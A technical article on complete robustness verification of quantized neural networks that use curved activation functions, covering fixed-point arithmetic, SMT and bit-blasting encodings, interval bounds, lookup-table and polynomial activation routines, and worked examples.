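# Complete robustness verification of quantized neural networks with activation functions that are not piecewise linear

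## Quantized networks, robustness and complete verification

A quantized neural network has weights and activations that are low-bit integers, often 8 bits wide. Processors evaluate it with integer or fixed-point arithmetic, whereas an ordinary network would need 32-bit floating-point numbers. Engineers quantize networks to run them in cars and on phones and other small devices, because small integers use less memory and integer circuits need less silicon and energy. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) gives the example of Tesla's Autopilot hardware, whose third version runs 8-bit networks.

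Quantized networks, like all other neural networks, are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are changes to the input that are too small for a person to notice but cause the network to make a mistake. For example, an image classifier that correctly recognizes a handwritten 9 may classify it as a 3 after someone slightly changes the pixels. Testing can find attacks but cannot show that none exist, so a mathematical proof is desirable where safety matters. A complete verifier is a program that either proves that no attack exists or produces one.

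The first complete verifiers for networks quantized to more than one bit used general-purpose logic solvers and handled only piecewise-linear activation functions, which consist of a few straight pieces. Many networks use curved functions instead, such as the sigmoid, tanh, GELU or SiLU.

### What one layer computes

In fixed-point arithmetic with F fractional bits, the integer v represents the real number v/2ᶠ. With F = 4, for example, the integer 24 represents 1.5. The product of two such integers has 2F fractional bits, so a quantized layer, unlike a real-valued one, has to scale it back down before the next layer can use it.

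Henzinger and colleagues define the layer in three steps. A neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ, integer weights w₁ to wₙ and integer bias b first computes a wide sum, the pre-activation:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

It then requantizes the sum, which means dividing by a power of two and rounding down. On a binary machine this is a shift to the right by k places:

r = ⌊s / 2ᵏ⌋

Finally it applies the activation function. For the clipped ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and cuts off large ones, this is

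y = max(0, min(2ᴺ − 1, r))

For example, a neuron might have weights 3 and −2, bias 5, a shift of k = 3 and a cap of 15 (N = 4). On the inputs 50 and 20, the sum is 150 − 40 + 5 = 115. The shift divides this by 8 to get 14.375 and rounds down, so the output is 14. On the inputs 60 and 20, the sum is 145, the shifted value is 18, and the cap reduces it to 15. On the inputs 5 and 20, the sum is −20, the shifted value is −3, and the output is 0.

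The sum needs more bits than the values it is computed from. Henzinger and colleagues give 2k + log₂(n) + 1 bits as the safe width for summing n products of k-bit numbers, or about 27 bits for 8-bit values and the 784 pixels of a small image. Deployed code usually keeps the sum in a 32-bit register.

Published definitions of quantized networks differ in details that affect the result. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) allows a general multiplier in place of the power of two and any monotone activation function in place of the ReLU. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) rounds to the nearest integer. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) adds the bias after the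 shift. It also describes the rounding as truncation toward zero, but its formula uses an arithmetic right shift, which rounds down.

The two rules give different results for negative sums. In the last example above, −20/8 = −2.5 becomes −3 under one rule and −2 under the other. The ReLU removes this difference, since both values clip to 0. The difference can remain if the bias is added after the division. Shifting then turns the sum of products 15 − 40 = −25 into −4, while truncation turns it into −3, and adding a bias of 5 gives an output of 1 or 2. A sigmoid would preserve the difference in both cases, because it maps distinct negative inputs to distinct outputs. A verifier therefore has to use the same rounding as the code that will run.

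### Robustness and the verdicts of a verifier

A classifier has one output neuron per class and picks the class with the largest output. It is robust at an input a, within the robustness radius ε, if it picks the same class for every input x that differs from a by at most ε in each coordinate. In symbols, class(x) = class(a) for all x with ‖x − a‖∞ ≤ ε, where the maximum norm ‖x − a‖∞ is the largest absolute difference in any coordinate. For an image with 8-bit pixels, ε = 1 lets an attacker change every pixel by at most one grey level.

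When the numbers are integers, the conventions for the radius and for ties need checking. Lechner and colleagues write the condition with a strict inequality, so a radius of 1 would admit only the original image, but their algorithm starts from the box that runs from a − ε to a + ε. Small integer outputs can easily tie. Giacobbe and colleagues count a tie for first place as robust, while Lechner and colleagues award it to the class with the smallest index, so a tie can be an attack.

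The box contains finitely many integer inputs, so in principle a computer could try them all. But for 784 pixels and ε = 1 there are up to 3⁷⁸⁴ images, about 10³⁷⁴, which is far too many to enumerate, so verifiers are needed.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a network robust when it is not. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always ends with a correct proof or a real counterexample. An incomplete verifier may stop without an answer. Definitions of completeness vary in the literature. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every true property. Under that definition, a program that looks for attacks and reports "robust" whenever it finds none is complete, though it is not sound. Lechner and colleagues use the stronger definition given at the start of this paragraph.

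A run on a picture of a 9 with ε = 1 can end in four ways:

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Proof | Every picture within one grey level per pixel keeps the label 9. |
| Counterexample | The verifier returns a picture with 40 slightly brighter pixels, which the network labels 3. |
| Unknown | The computed bounds put the score for 9 between 40 and 60 and the score for 3 between 35 and 45, and the method has no way to tighten them. |
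| Timeout | Sixteen hours pass and the solver is still searching. |

A complete method is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has unlimited time and memory, so it can still time out in practice. Incomplete methods can time out too, but only they return "unknown" by design. Giacobbe and colleagues set a limit of sixteen hours per image, and on 56 of their 300 test images, at least one of the methods they compared timed out.

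### Why a proof about the real-valued network does not carry over

Verifiers for real-valued networks are older than those for quantized ones and handle larger networks. However, Giacobbe and colleagues showed that a result verified before quantization may not hold afterwards, and that using more bits does not reliably restore it.

The cause is rounding. In the simplest example from Giacobbe and colleagues, 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one fractional bit, to 1/4 with two and to 3/8 with three. Suppose a classifier has its decision threshold at 0.3. The exact value, 0.3125, is above the threshold, as are the one-bit and three-bit values, but the two-bit value is below it. They also built a network with one input, four hidden neurons and two outputs in which rounding makes robustness depend on the number of bits. At the input 3/2 with radius 1, the version with two fractional bits is vulnerable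 to attack, while the versions with one and three bits are robust. At the input 9/2 with radius 2, only the two-bit version is robust. The three-bit version computes the same values as the real-valued network, so the real-valued network's robustness or vulnerability need not carry over to all its quantized versions.

They then measured how often this happens in a trained network with 890 neurons that classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset of small greyscale images. They quantized the network to between 6 and 10 bits and compared the exact verdict for each version with the verdict for the real-valued network. The results below cover the 244 images for which every check finished.

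| Bits | Real-valued network robust, quantized one open to attack | Real-valued network open to attack, quantized one robust | Accuracy without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% | 73.4% |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% | 91.8% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% | 92.2% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 94.3% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 95.5% |

The 25 percent figure probably overstates the problem. The 6-bit network misclassified more than a quarter of the unaltered images, and its robust accuracy, 69.7 percent, was less than four points below its plain accuracy. Most of the disagreement at 6 bits therefore seems to arise because quantization made the network less accurate overall. At 9 and 10 bits, the disagreement shrinks to one image in each direction. That error rate could be acceptable for a rough estimate of robustness, but it means that the real-valued verdict cannot be treated as a proof about the integer code.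 Attacks also transferred poorly, with a fifth of those found on the real-valued network failing against the 10-bit version. Giacobbe and colleagues also found images on which the 7-bit network was robust but the 9-bit and 10-bit networks were not, so the non-monotone behaviour also occurs outside the constructed example.

Searching for attacks directly on the quantized network avoids the mismatch, but failing to find one does not prove that the network is robust. At 7 bits, the gradient-based search that Giacobbe and colleagues tested found no attack on about a tenth of the vulnerable images.

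Floating-point networks also have a gap between the mathematical model and the deployed program. Szász and colleagues trace it to the order of additions. In double precision with downward rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right and 1 in a different order. Integer addition gives the same total in any order if the register is wide enough. In this one respect, quantized networks are easier to verify, because a verifier can reproduce their arithmetic exactly.

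### Asking an SMT solver

For this, Giacobbe and colleagues used a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers, bit-vectors or arrays can be satisfied. If some choice of values makes the formula true, the solver returns "sat", usually with those values, and if no choice does, it returns "unsat". For some kinds of formula, it may also return "unknown".

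Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues (2025) explain in their tutorial *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* that to prove a statement with such a tool, one asserts the assumptions together with the negation of the statement. If the combination is unsatisfiable, the statement follows from the assumptions. A robustness query therefore has three parts: the input x lies in the box around a, the outputs z are what the network computes from x, and some wrong class beats the right class c.

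(a − ε ≤ x ≤ a + ε) and (z = f(x)) and (zⱼ > z꜀ for some j ≠ c)

"Unsat" proves robustness, because it means that no input in the box changes the label. "Sat" comes with an attack, a concrete input x that does change the label.

The answer depends on the theory, which determines the objects and operations that the formula may use, including what "+" means. In the SMT-LIB standard, the common input language of these solvers, *FixedSizeBitVectors* (Barrett, Fontaine and colleagues, 2010) defines addition of m-bit vectors as ordinary addition followed by taking the remainder modulo 2ᵐ. With three bits, for example, 7 + 1 is 0. Machine integers behave the same way.

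What a verifier proves depends on the theory used to encode the network, as a toy classifier shows. It takes a three-bit unsigned integer x, adds 1, keeps the lowest three bits and outputs "high" if the result is at least 4. At x = 5 the output is "high", and with radius 2 the input ranges from 3 to 7. Over the real numbers, x + 1 lies between 4 and 8, so the query for a counterexample is unsatisfiable and the classifier appears robust. Over three-bit vectors, x = 7 satisfies the query because the sum wraps around to 0. Giacobbe and colleagues give their sums enough bits to rule out overflow, as the deployed systems they have in mind do.

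### Bit-blasting

The usual way to solve a bit-vector formula is bit-blasting, which translates its operations into a Boolean circuit and passes the circuit to a SAT solver, a program for formulas whose variables are only true or false. Niemetz, Preiner and Zohar (2024), in *Scalable Bit-Blasting with Abstractions*, call it the dominant approach. Niemetz and Preiner (2026), in *Bit-Precise Interpolation in Bitwuzla*, say the main bit-vector procedure in Bitwuzla is based on it. Bitwuzla is the successor to Boolector, the solver the early verifiers used.

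The toy classifier is small enough to bit-blast by hand. Write x as three bits x₂x₁x₀, so that its value is 4x₂ + 2x₁ + x₀. Adding 1 carries into the top place exactly when both lower bits are 1. The top bit of the sum is therefore

s₂ = x₂ xor (x₁ and x₀)

and "high" means s₂ = 1. The negated property is s₂ = 0, which holds when x₂ equals (x₁ and x₀).

With radius 1, the input is 4, 5 or 6, so x₂ is 1 and (x₁ and x₀) is 0. The negated property requires these two values to be equal, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the classifier is robust. With radius 2, the input runs from 3 to 7, so at least one of x₂ and (x₁ and x₀) is 1. Since they must be equal, both are 1, which leaves only x = 111, or 7, the attack found above.

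A SAT solver does the same kind of reasoning on formulas that may have millions of variables. The search must end because there are finitely many bits, which makes the method complete. Its running time depends heavily on the arithmetic. In *Further Steps Down The Wrong Path*, Brain (2021) counts the clauses, the elementary constraints of a SAT problem, that each operation needs. A shift by a fixed number of places needs none, because it only renames bits. Adding two n-bit numbers takes about 14n clauses. For multiplication, the number of clauses grows with the square of n, and the most common circuit for multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 16,960. Multiplying by a known constant takes fewer, which helps because the weights of a trained network are constants. However, the classifier that Henzinger and colleagues verified had 52,650 parameters, and almost all of them are used in multiplications.

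### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation handles a whole box of inputs with less computation, by computing a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. For example, the neuron from before has weights 3 and −2, bias 5, a shift of 3 and a cap of 15. If its inputs are 50 and 20, each with an error of up to 1, the sum at the centre is 115. The errors can move it by at most |3| · 1 + |−2| · 1 = 5, so it lies between 110 and 120. Shifting these bounds gives 13 and 15, and the clipped ReLU leaves both unchanged, so the output lies between 13 and 15.

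Handling only the two ends of an interval is valid because rounding down and clipping never reverse the order of two numbers. The sigmoid and tanh also preserve order because they always increase, which is why Lechner and colleagues require only a monotone activation function. GELU and SiLU dip slightly below zero before they rise, so they may reach their lowest value on the interval strictly between its ends.

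If the lower bound for the right class exceeds the upper bound for every other class, the network is robust on the whole box. The method is sound but incomplete, because it does not track how neurons depend on each other. Suppose two identical neurons both lie between 13 and 15 and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The interval calculation allows anything from −2 to 2, although the true difference is always 0. These errors add up over the layers until the output ranges overlap and the verdict is "unknown". More refined methods, such as the zonotopes of Debbas and colleagues, track some of these dependencies but take more computing time. The same paper describes the exact methods, including SMT solving, as sound and complete but computationally demanding and hard to scale.

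### Straight and curved activations

The graph of the ReLU, max(0, x), is flat to the left of zero and a line of slope 1 to the right. The clipped ReLU adds a second flat piece at the cap. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), rises from 0 toward 1 in an S-shaped curve with no straight segments.

Quantization turns the graphs of the clipped ReLU and the sigmoid into staircases. Between the two flat ends of the quantized clipped ReLU, every step has the same width and height, so a shift and two comparisons describe it completely. The steps of a quantized sigmoid have equal heights but very unequal widths. If its output is rounded down to sixteenths, the step just above x = 0 is 0.25 wide, the step at 14/16 is 0.76 wide, and the step at 15/16 extends to infinity. Describing the sigmoid's staircase requires either a list of the inputs at which it jumps or a formula that generates them, and the bit-vector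 theory has no exponential function from which to build such a formula.

On the device, an integer routine computes the sigmoid, and it too has finitely many inputs. Nothing in the definition of completeness excludes the sigmoid. Lechner and colleagues acknowledge that SMT methods could in theory cover such functions through more expressive theories, but only inefficiently. Why have complete SMT verifiers stayed with the ReLU, and how much more computation would other activation functions require?

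## What the deployed activation function computes

A verifier must model the integer routine that the device runs in place of the sigmoid or another curved function. The method of Lechner and colleagues assumes that someone supplies a bit-vector version of each activation function. Engineers use four kinds of routine: a full lookup table, a coarser table with interpolation, an integer polynomial, and a conversion to floating point and back. Their outputs can differ for the same input, so a proof about one routine does not apply to another.

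### Full tables for 8-bit inputs

An 8-bit input has only 256 possible values, so a compiler can evaluate the real function at each of them in advance, round the results and store them in a lookup table. The device then reads one entry per neuron. The *TOSA 1.0.2 specification*, which defines a common set of operations for machine-learning software and chips, includes a TABLE operator for this. For 8-bit inputs, it returns one of 256 stored 8-bit values, and a conforming chip must reproduce the result exactly.

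The entries depend on how the integers represent real numbers. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, written for software that runs networks on phones and other small devices, uses the formula

real value = (integer − zero point) × scale

Sigmoid outputs must have a scale of 1/256 and a zero point of −128, and tanh outputs a scale of 1/128 and a zero point of 0. The input scale varies from layer to layer. Suppose it is 1/16, with a zero point of 0. The input 16 then represents 1, and sigmoid(1) is 0.7311. Dividing by the output scale gives 187.2, which rounds to 187, and adding the output zero point gives the table entry 59. The input 127 represents 7.94, and the same calculation gives 128. The largest signed 8-bit integer is 127, so the entry becomes 127.

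A layer with a different input scale has a different table. Google also warns that results on some hardware may deviate slightly from the specification and not be bit-exact. The reliable way to get the table is to read it from the compiled model or to run the device's routine on all 256 inputs.

Such tables are common. Gustavsson's *TOSA*, a change to the compiler for Arm's Ethos-U processors, maps the 8-bit TABLE operator, sigmoid and tanh to lookup tables. Ambiq's microcontroller compiler builds a 256-entry table for tanh from the scales and zero points of its input and output. *Memory-Efficient Integer-Only Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses 8-bit tables for GELU and for the exponential inside the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. The index into the GELU table consists of an integer and an exponent that sets the integer's scale. The same integer can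 therefore give different outputs, so a verifier needs the exponent too.

### Tables with interpolation

A full table for 16-bit inputs would need 65,536 entries. TOSA uses 513 and interpolates between them. The routine adds 32,768 to the input to make it non-negative, takes the upper nine bits as an index i and the lower seven bits as a fraction f, and computes

y = 128 · T[i] + (T[i + 1] − T[i]) · f

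The result has seven extra fractional bits, which a later rescaling step removes.

For example, suppose the table holds the sigmoid from −16 to 16 in steps of 1/16, with outputs multiplied by 32,768. The input 1,000 represents 1,000/2,048, or about 0.488. Its index is 263 and its fraction is 104. The neighbouring entries are 19,912 and 20,397, the scaled values of the sigmoid at 0.4375 and 0.5. The formula gives 2,599,176, and dividing by 128 gives 20,306, which represents 0.6197. This agrees with the true sigmoid to four decimal places.

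Before the final rounding, the 16-bit TOSA sigmoid is piecewise linear in the literal sense, with 512 segments compared with three for the clipped ReLU.

Chip makers also interpolate for inputs with fewer bits. AMD's *Lookup Tables*, part of the documentation for its AI Engine processors, describes tables of slopes and offsets for 8-bit and 16-bit integers. An example in AMD's *Lookup Table Configuration* (2026) has 16 segments with 16 interpolation points each. An 8-bit sigmoid computed from such a table can differ from one read from a table of all 256 values. *TriGen* (2026), a design for a processor that runs language models, combines a compact table of values with a 256-entry table of errors. It also relies on SiLU approaching ReLU for large inputs.

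### Integer polynomials

Kim, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *I-BERT*, avoided tables because they can strain chips with little memory and slow them down. They wanted to run BERT-style language models entirely in integer arithmetic, and these models use GELU, which is defined as

GELU(x) = x · ½ · [1 + erf(x/√2)]

The error function erf is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. Kim and colleagues replaced it with a clipped parabola:

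L(x) = sgn(x) · [a · (min(|x|, −b) + b)² + 1], with a = −0.2888 and b = −1.769

An integer processor can evaluate this if the software first converts the constants to integers. Take x = 1 at a scale of 0.01, so that the stored integer is q = 100. Dividing by √2 changes only the scale, to 0.00707. At that scale b becomes −251. The constant 1, divided by a and by the square of the scale, becomes −69,253. The routine then computes

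(100 − 251)² − 69,253 = −46,452

To add the 1 inside the square brackets of the GELU formula, it adds −69,253 again. It then multiplies by q:

100 · (−46,452 − 69,253) = −11,570,500

With a scale of −7.22 · 10⁻⁸, this result represents 0.835, while the true value of GELU(1) is 0.841. The largest error of the polynomial version over inputs from −4 to 4 is 0.018.

Two features of the routine matter for verification. It squares one unknown number and multiplies two others together, whereas the weighted sums in a network only multiply unknowns by constants. Each intermediate product also needs twice the bit width of its inputs to rule out overflow.

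A verifier should base its proofs on the arithmetic in the running code, not on the published pseudocode. The pseudocode rounds the output scale of the parabola down to an integer, which in the example above would turn −0.0000144 into −1 and make the result meaningless, so the running code must do something else.

For the exponential, Kim and colleagues write a non-positive number x as −z · ln 2 + p, where z is a whole number and p lies between −ln 2 and 0. Then eˣ equals eᵖ shifted right by z places, and a parabola suffices for eᵖ:

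eᵖ ≈ 0.3585 · (p + 1.353)² + 0.344

The largest error is 0.0019, which is less than the 0.0039 between neighbouring values of an 8-bit number that covers the range from 0 to 1. The segments do not quite meet, though. As x decreases past −ln 2, the approximation rises from 0.50009 to 0.50014, while the true exponential falls. This rise is too small to appear in an 8-bit output, but in a 16-bit output with steps of 1/65,536 it is a jump of about three steps in the wrong direction. A sigmoid built on this exponential could inherit the defect. Lechner and colleagues need monotone activation functions for their bounds to be correct, so one should check that the routine's actual outputs are monotone even when the original function is.

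Researchers are still developing such methods. *QUARK* (2025) and *Enabling Fully Integer-Only Inference for Lightweight Detection Transformers* (2026) both start from the approximation GELU(x) ≈ x · sigmoid(1.702x). QUARK computes the sigmoid as a softmax over two values, while the detection method builds its exponential from additions and shifts. The detection method improves on an earlier routine, ShiftGELU, by treating each neuron separately. ShiftGELU subtracts the largest value in a whole vector before exponentiating, so a neuron's output depends on the other values in the vector and no single-input table can describe it.

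### Conversion to floating point and back

Software can also multiply the integer by its scale, evaluate the activation function in floating point, and quantize the result. Kim and colleagues note that earlier quantized language models did this, and that this method rules out chips without floating-point units, such as some of Arm's Cortex-M processors.

The method is still used where such units exist. Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*, quantized networks that classify graph nodes. They used PyTorch's dynamic quantization, which stores weights as 8-bit integers but keeps activations in floating point between operations. Quantization generally changed accuracy by no more than one percentage point, whether the networks used ReLU, GELU, SiLU or the sigmoid.

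If all scales are fixed, the conversion is still a function from 256 integers to 256 integers, and running the code on all 256 inputs produces its table. The run should use the same mathematical library as the device, because a difference in the last bit of the exponential can change the rounded result. Dynamic quantization has no fixed table because the software chooses the scale at run time, so the same integer can represent different real numbers for different network inputs.

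### The example network

The running example is a network with two 4-bit inputs, x₁ and x₂, which range from 0 to 15. It has two neurons with the pre-activations

u₁ = x₁ − x₂ and u₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 8

The network clips each of them to the range from −8 to 7 and then applies a quantized sigmoid:

S(u) = round(15 · sigmoid(u/2)), with halves rounded up

The 16 possible inputs give this table:

| u | −8 | −7 | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
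|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S(u) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 14 | 15 |

The rounding rule is part of the definition, since rounding down would change eight of the 16 entries. The scores for the two classes are

A = S(u₁) + 1 and B = S(u₂)

At the input (5, 3), u₁ is 2 and u₂ is 0, so the scores are 12 and 8 and the network picks class A. The property to verify is that A stays above B for every input within the robustness radius ε = 1. There are only nine such inputs, and their scores A and B are:

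| | x₂ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₂ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 4 | 12, 4 | 10, 6 | 9, 8 |
| x₁ = 5 | 13, 6 | 12, 8 | 10, 9 |
| x₁ = 6 | 14, 8 | 13, 9 | 12, 11 |

A is larger in every case, so the network is robust. A short proof shows this without the table. The difference u₁ − u₂ equals 8 − 2x₂, which is not negative when x₂ is at most 4. Since S never decreases, S(u₁) is at least S(u₂), and the extra 1 makes A larger. With ε = 2 the property fails, for example at (5, 5), where the scores are 9 and 11.

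### Every quantized activation is a step function

S is a staircase function that maps 16 integers to 13 different values, with 12 jumps. Any function from N-bit integers to integers has at most 2ᴺ − 1 jumps. On the inputs from −8 to 7, the ReLU returns 0 for the first nine and then increases by 1 at each input from 1 to 7, so it has seven jumps.

Once quantized, piecewise linear and curved activation functions differ only in the length of their descriptions. A shift and two comparisons are enough to describe the clipped ReLU at any bit width, but no rule that short produces S, which repeats some values and skips 5, 7 and 10. The shortest practical description of S may be its table.

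Hardware can remove even this difference. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) lists ReLU6 (ReLU capped at 6), hard sigmoid, tanh, GELU and SiLU all as lookup tables.

When the device looks up the activation of an 8-bit value in a table, its program does not compute the exponential, and 256 pairs of integers describe the function completely. Bit-vectors can represent those pairs, so in this case SMT methods do not need the more expressive theories that Lechner and colleagues say they would need to cover general activation functions. How fast a solver handles the table is a separate question.

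### Functions of the wide sum

A full table is practical only if the sum is requantized before the activation function is applied. In TOSA, a convolution produces a 32-bit or 48-bit sum, and a rescaling step reduces it to the final range before any 8-bit lookup. I-BERT instead applies its polynomials to the 32-bit sum and requantizes afterwards. A table for that function would have 2³² entries and take four gibibytes at one byte per entry, and a table for a 48-bit sum would take 256 tebibytes.

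With the clipped ReLU, rounding down before or after clipping gives the same result, provided that the cap is scaled to match. The order does matter for the sigmoid. Suppose the sum in the example network had two more fractional bits, so that the integer 11 represented 2.75. Requantizing first would round 2.75 down to 2, and S(2) is 11. Applying the sigmoid first would give 15 · sigmoid(1.375) = 11.97, which rounds to 12.

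In Google's specification, each output channel of a convolution or fully connected layer can have its own weight scale, but the layer's 8-bit outputs share a single scale. An activation function applied after requantization therefore needs only one table for the whole layer. If it is applied before requantization, the same integer sum can represent a different real number in each channel, so a layer with 512 channels may need 512 different functions.

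A list of thresholds is far shorter than a full table. A function that never decreases and has an 8-bit output can jump at most 255 times, no matter how wide its input is. The sigmoid in the example network would need at most 15 thresholds even on a 32-bit sum. GELU needs a few more, because its output falls slightly before it rises. If the routine is monotone, a binary search finds each threshold in about 32 evaluations. Otherwise, an ordinary computer can run the routine on all 4.3 billion sums in minutes and record every jump. Computing every entry of the full table once is therefore feasible, but the table is impractically large to store or put into a formula.

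### Replacing the curved activation

An engineer who controls the design can avoid the problem by deploying a different function. The hard sigmoid replaces the S-curve with two flat pieces and a sloped one:

hard sigmoid(x) = ReLU6(x + 3)/6

In the example network, replacing the sigmoid with the hard sigmoid changes S into

H(u) = ⌊(5u + 32)/4⌋, clipped to the range from 0 to 15

Computing H takes a multiplication by a constant, an addition, a shift and two comparisons. H differs from S in seven of the 16 entries, each time by 1. The network remains robust at (5, 3) because H, like S, never decreases, so the short proof still applies. At (11, 5), however, the sigmoid network gives both classes a score of 15, while the hard-sigmoid network gives A 16 and B 15, so A is above B only in the hard-sigmoid network. A proof about the hard-sigmoid network is therefore useful only if the device runs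 that network.

Hard swish is x times the hard sigmoid of x, and it approximates SiLU. Between −3 and 3 it equals x(x + 3)/6, so it is piecewise quadratic and still requires multiplying unknowns. The corresponding approximation of GELU, h-GELU, has the same drawback. Kim and colleagues compared h-GELU with exact GELU on four language tasks, using RoBERTa-Large. The average score was 92.3 with exact GELU, 92.0 with h-GELU and 92.7 with their own polynomial. They describe the average loss from h-GELU as 0.5 points, but the scores they report differ by 0.3. Even that difference may be noise, since the polynomial scored 0.4 points higher than the function it approximates and they had no explanation for this.

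Another option is to train a network with GELU and turn it gradually into a ReLU network. Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *λ-GELU*, used the function

f(x) = x · Φ(λx)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. With λ = 1 this is GELU, and as λ grows it approaches the ReLU. They let the network learn λ for each layer during the first quarter of training, then raised it steadily to about 160. Finally they replaced the function with the ReLU, without changing the weights again. The table shows validation accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

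| Dataset | GELU | ReLU from the start | GELU, then a direct swap to ReLU | λ-GELU, then a swap to ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census data) | 85 | 86 | 80 | 81 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86 | 86 | 83 | 85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95 | 95 | 92 | 95 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74 | 73 | 67 | 72 |
| TinyImageNet | 71–72 | 71 | 68 | 72 |

A direct swap lowers accuracy by three to seven percentage points. Gradual hardening avoids most of this loss on the four image datasets. Pérez-Corral and colleagues also count the Adult dataset as a success, because the final swap did not lower accuracy there. But hardening had already reduced it from 85 to 81 percent, so the whole procedure lost only one point less than a direct swap.

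Networks trained with the ReLU from the start, the simplest alternative, matched or beat the hardened networks on every dataset except TinyImageNet and were never more than about one point behind GELU. Gradual hardening also requires control over training, so it has little advantage on these tasks. All of these networks used floating point, so any loss from quantization would be additional.

Language models are harder to convert. Pérez-Corral and colleagues also trained GPT-2, a small language model, on the WikiText-2 dataset and measured its perplexity, where lower is better. Perplexity was 28.5 with GELU and 30.5, about 7 percent worse, when the model was trained with the ReLU from the start. Swapping in the ReLU after training severely damaged the model, even with hardening. This is surprising, because at λ = 160 the function differs from the ReLU by at most 0.001. If inputs and outputs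 both had steps of 1/16, their lookup tables would be identical. A possible explanation is that the procedure selects the checkpoint with the best validation score, which may come from early in the hardening phase, when λ is still small.

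## How SMT verifiers encode ReLU networks and what they gain from straight pieces

The first SMT verifiers for quantized networks accept only the clipped ReLU, but they mostly encode sums and rounding, which every quantized network has. Their published experiments help separate the steps that rely on the ReLU from those that would work with any activation function.

### One neuron as a formula

Giacobbe and colleagues describe each neuron with three bit-vector variables: the weighted sum, the scaled sum plus the bias, and the output. For a neuron with weights 3 and −2, a shift of 3, a bias of 1 and a cap of 15, the constraints are

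s = 3x₁ − 2x₂

t = ⌊s / 8⌋ + 1

y = 0 if t < 0, 15 if t ≥ 15, and t otherwise

On the inputs 50 and 20, s is 110, t is 13 + 1 = 14, and y is 14. A solver can also work backwards from the output. If y has to be 15, then t must be at least 15, so ⌊s/8⌋ must be at least 14 and s at least 112, which rules out the inputs 50 and 20.

The verifier encodes the division as an arithmetic right shift and the last constraint as two nested if-then-else operations. It repeats the three constraints for every neuron outside the input layer, or 106 times for the MNIST network with 890 neurons. It then restricts the inputs to the allowed box and requires that some wrong class score higher than the right one. Only the last of the three neuron constraints depends on the activation function.

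### Balanced sums

Each neuron in the first hidden layer of that network adds up 784 products. The device adds them one after another to a single register. A formula that copies this order contains a chain of 783 additions, and the first product passes through all of them. Giacobbe and colleagues instead split the sum into two halves, split each half again, and so on. For four products, this gives (a + b) + (c + d) instead of ((a + b) + c) + d. The number of additions stays the same, but no product passes through more than ten.

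Regrouping is safe for bit-vectors because addition that wraps around gives the same total in any order. It would not be safe for a device whose register saturates, meaning it stays at its largest value instead of wrapping. A register that saturates at 7 computes 7 + 3 − 5 as 2 from left to right, but as 5 if it starts with 3 − 5. There, the verifier must keep the original order or show that the register never saturates.

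The table gives the median time that the solver Boolector needed per image, with a limit of 16 hours.

| Bits | Sums in device order | Balanced sums |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 h 25 min | 18 min |
| 7 | timeout | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 | timeout | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 | timeout | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 | timeout | 8 h 58 min |

At 6 bits, balancing makes the solver about 11 times faster. Giacobbe and colleagues report this speedup but do not explain it. A likely reason is that a decision about one product affects the total after fewer steps. They also say the running time roughly doubles with each bit, but their median times increase fivefold from 6 to 7 bits and only about 1.6-fold from 9 to 10.

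The choice of solver mattered even more. At 6 bits, Z3 and Yices2 ran out of time and CVC4 ran out of memory, even with balanced sums. On a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons, Boolector proved 99 percent of the tested images robust at 6 bits, with a median time of 3 hours 39 minutes, but timed out on every image at 7 bits and above.

Baranowski and co-authors (2020) defined a separate SMT theory for fixed-point arithmetic, so that a formula can use fixed-point numbers directly instead of encoding their bits. Henzinger and colleagues write that quantized networks fit this theory very naturally, but that its solvers were prototypes and could handle only small networks. The theory makes sums and rounding easier to express, but the sigmoid would still need a table or an approximation.

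### Three ways to shrink the formula

Henzinger and colleagues proved the general problem PSPACE-hard. They also kept the bit-vector encoding and simplified it before the solver starts. They first use interval bound propagation to compute a lower bound lb and an upper bound ub for every variable.

The bounds often rule out some of the ReLU's pieces for a neuron, so the verifier deletes those branches from the formula. For example, the neuron from the introduction has weights 3 and −2, adds a bias of 5 before shifting by 3, and has a cap of 15. Each input may change by 1.

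| Inputs | Range of the shifted sum r | What remains of the activation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 20 | −4 to −2 | 0 |
| 13 and 20 | −1 to 1 | max(0, r) |
| 50 and 20 | 13 to 15 | r |
| 53 and 20 | 14 to 16 | min(15, r) |
| 60 and 20 | 17 to 18 | 15 |

In three of the five rows, the solver has no comparison left to decide. The full function is still needed only if the range extends both below zero and above the cap.

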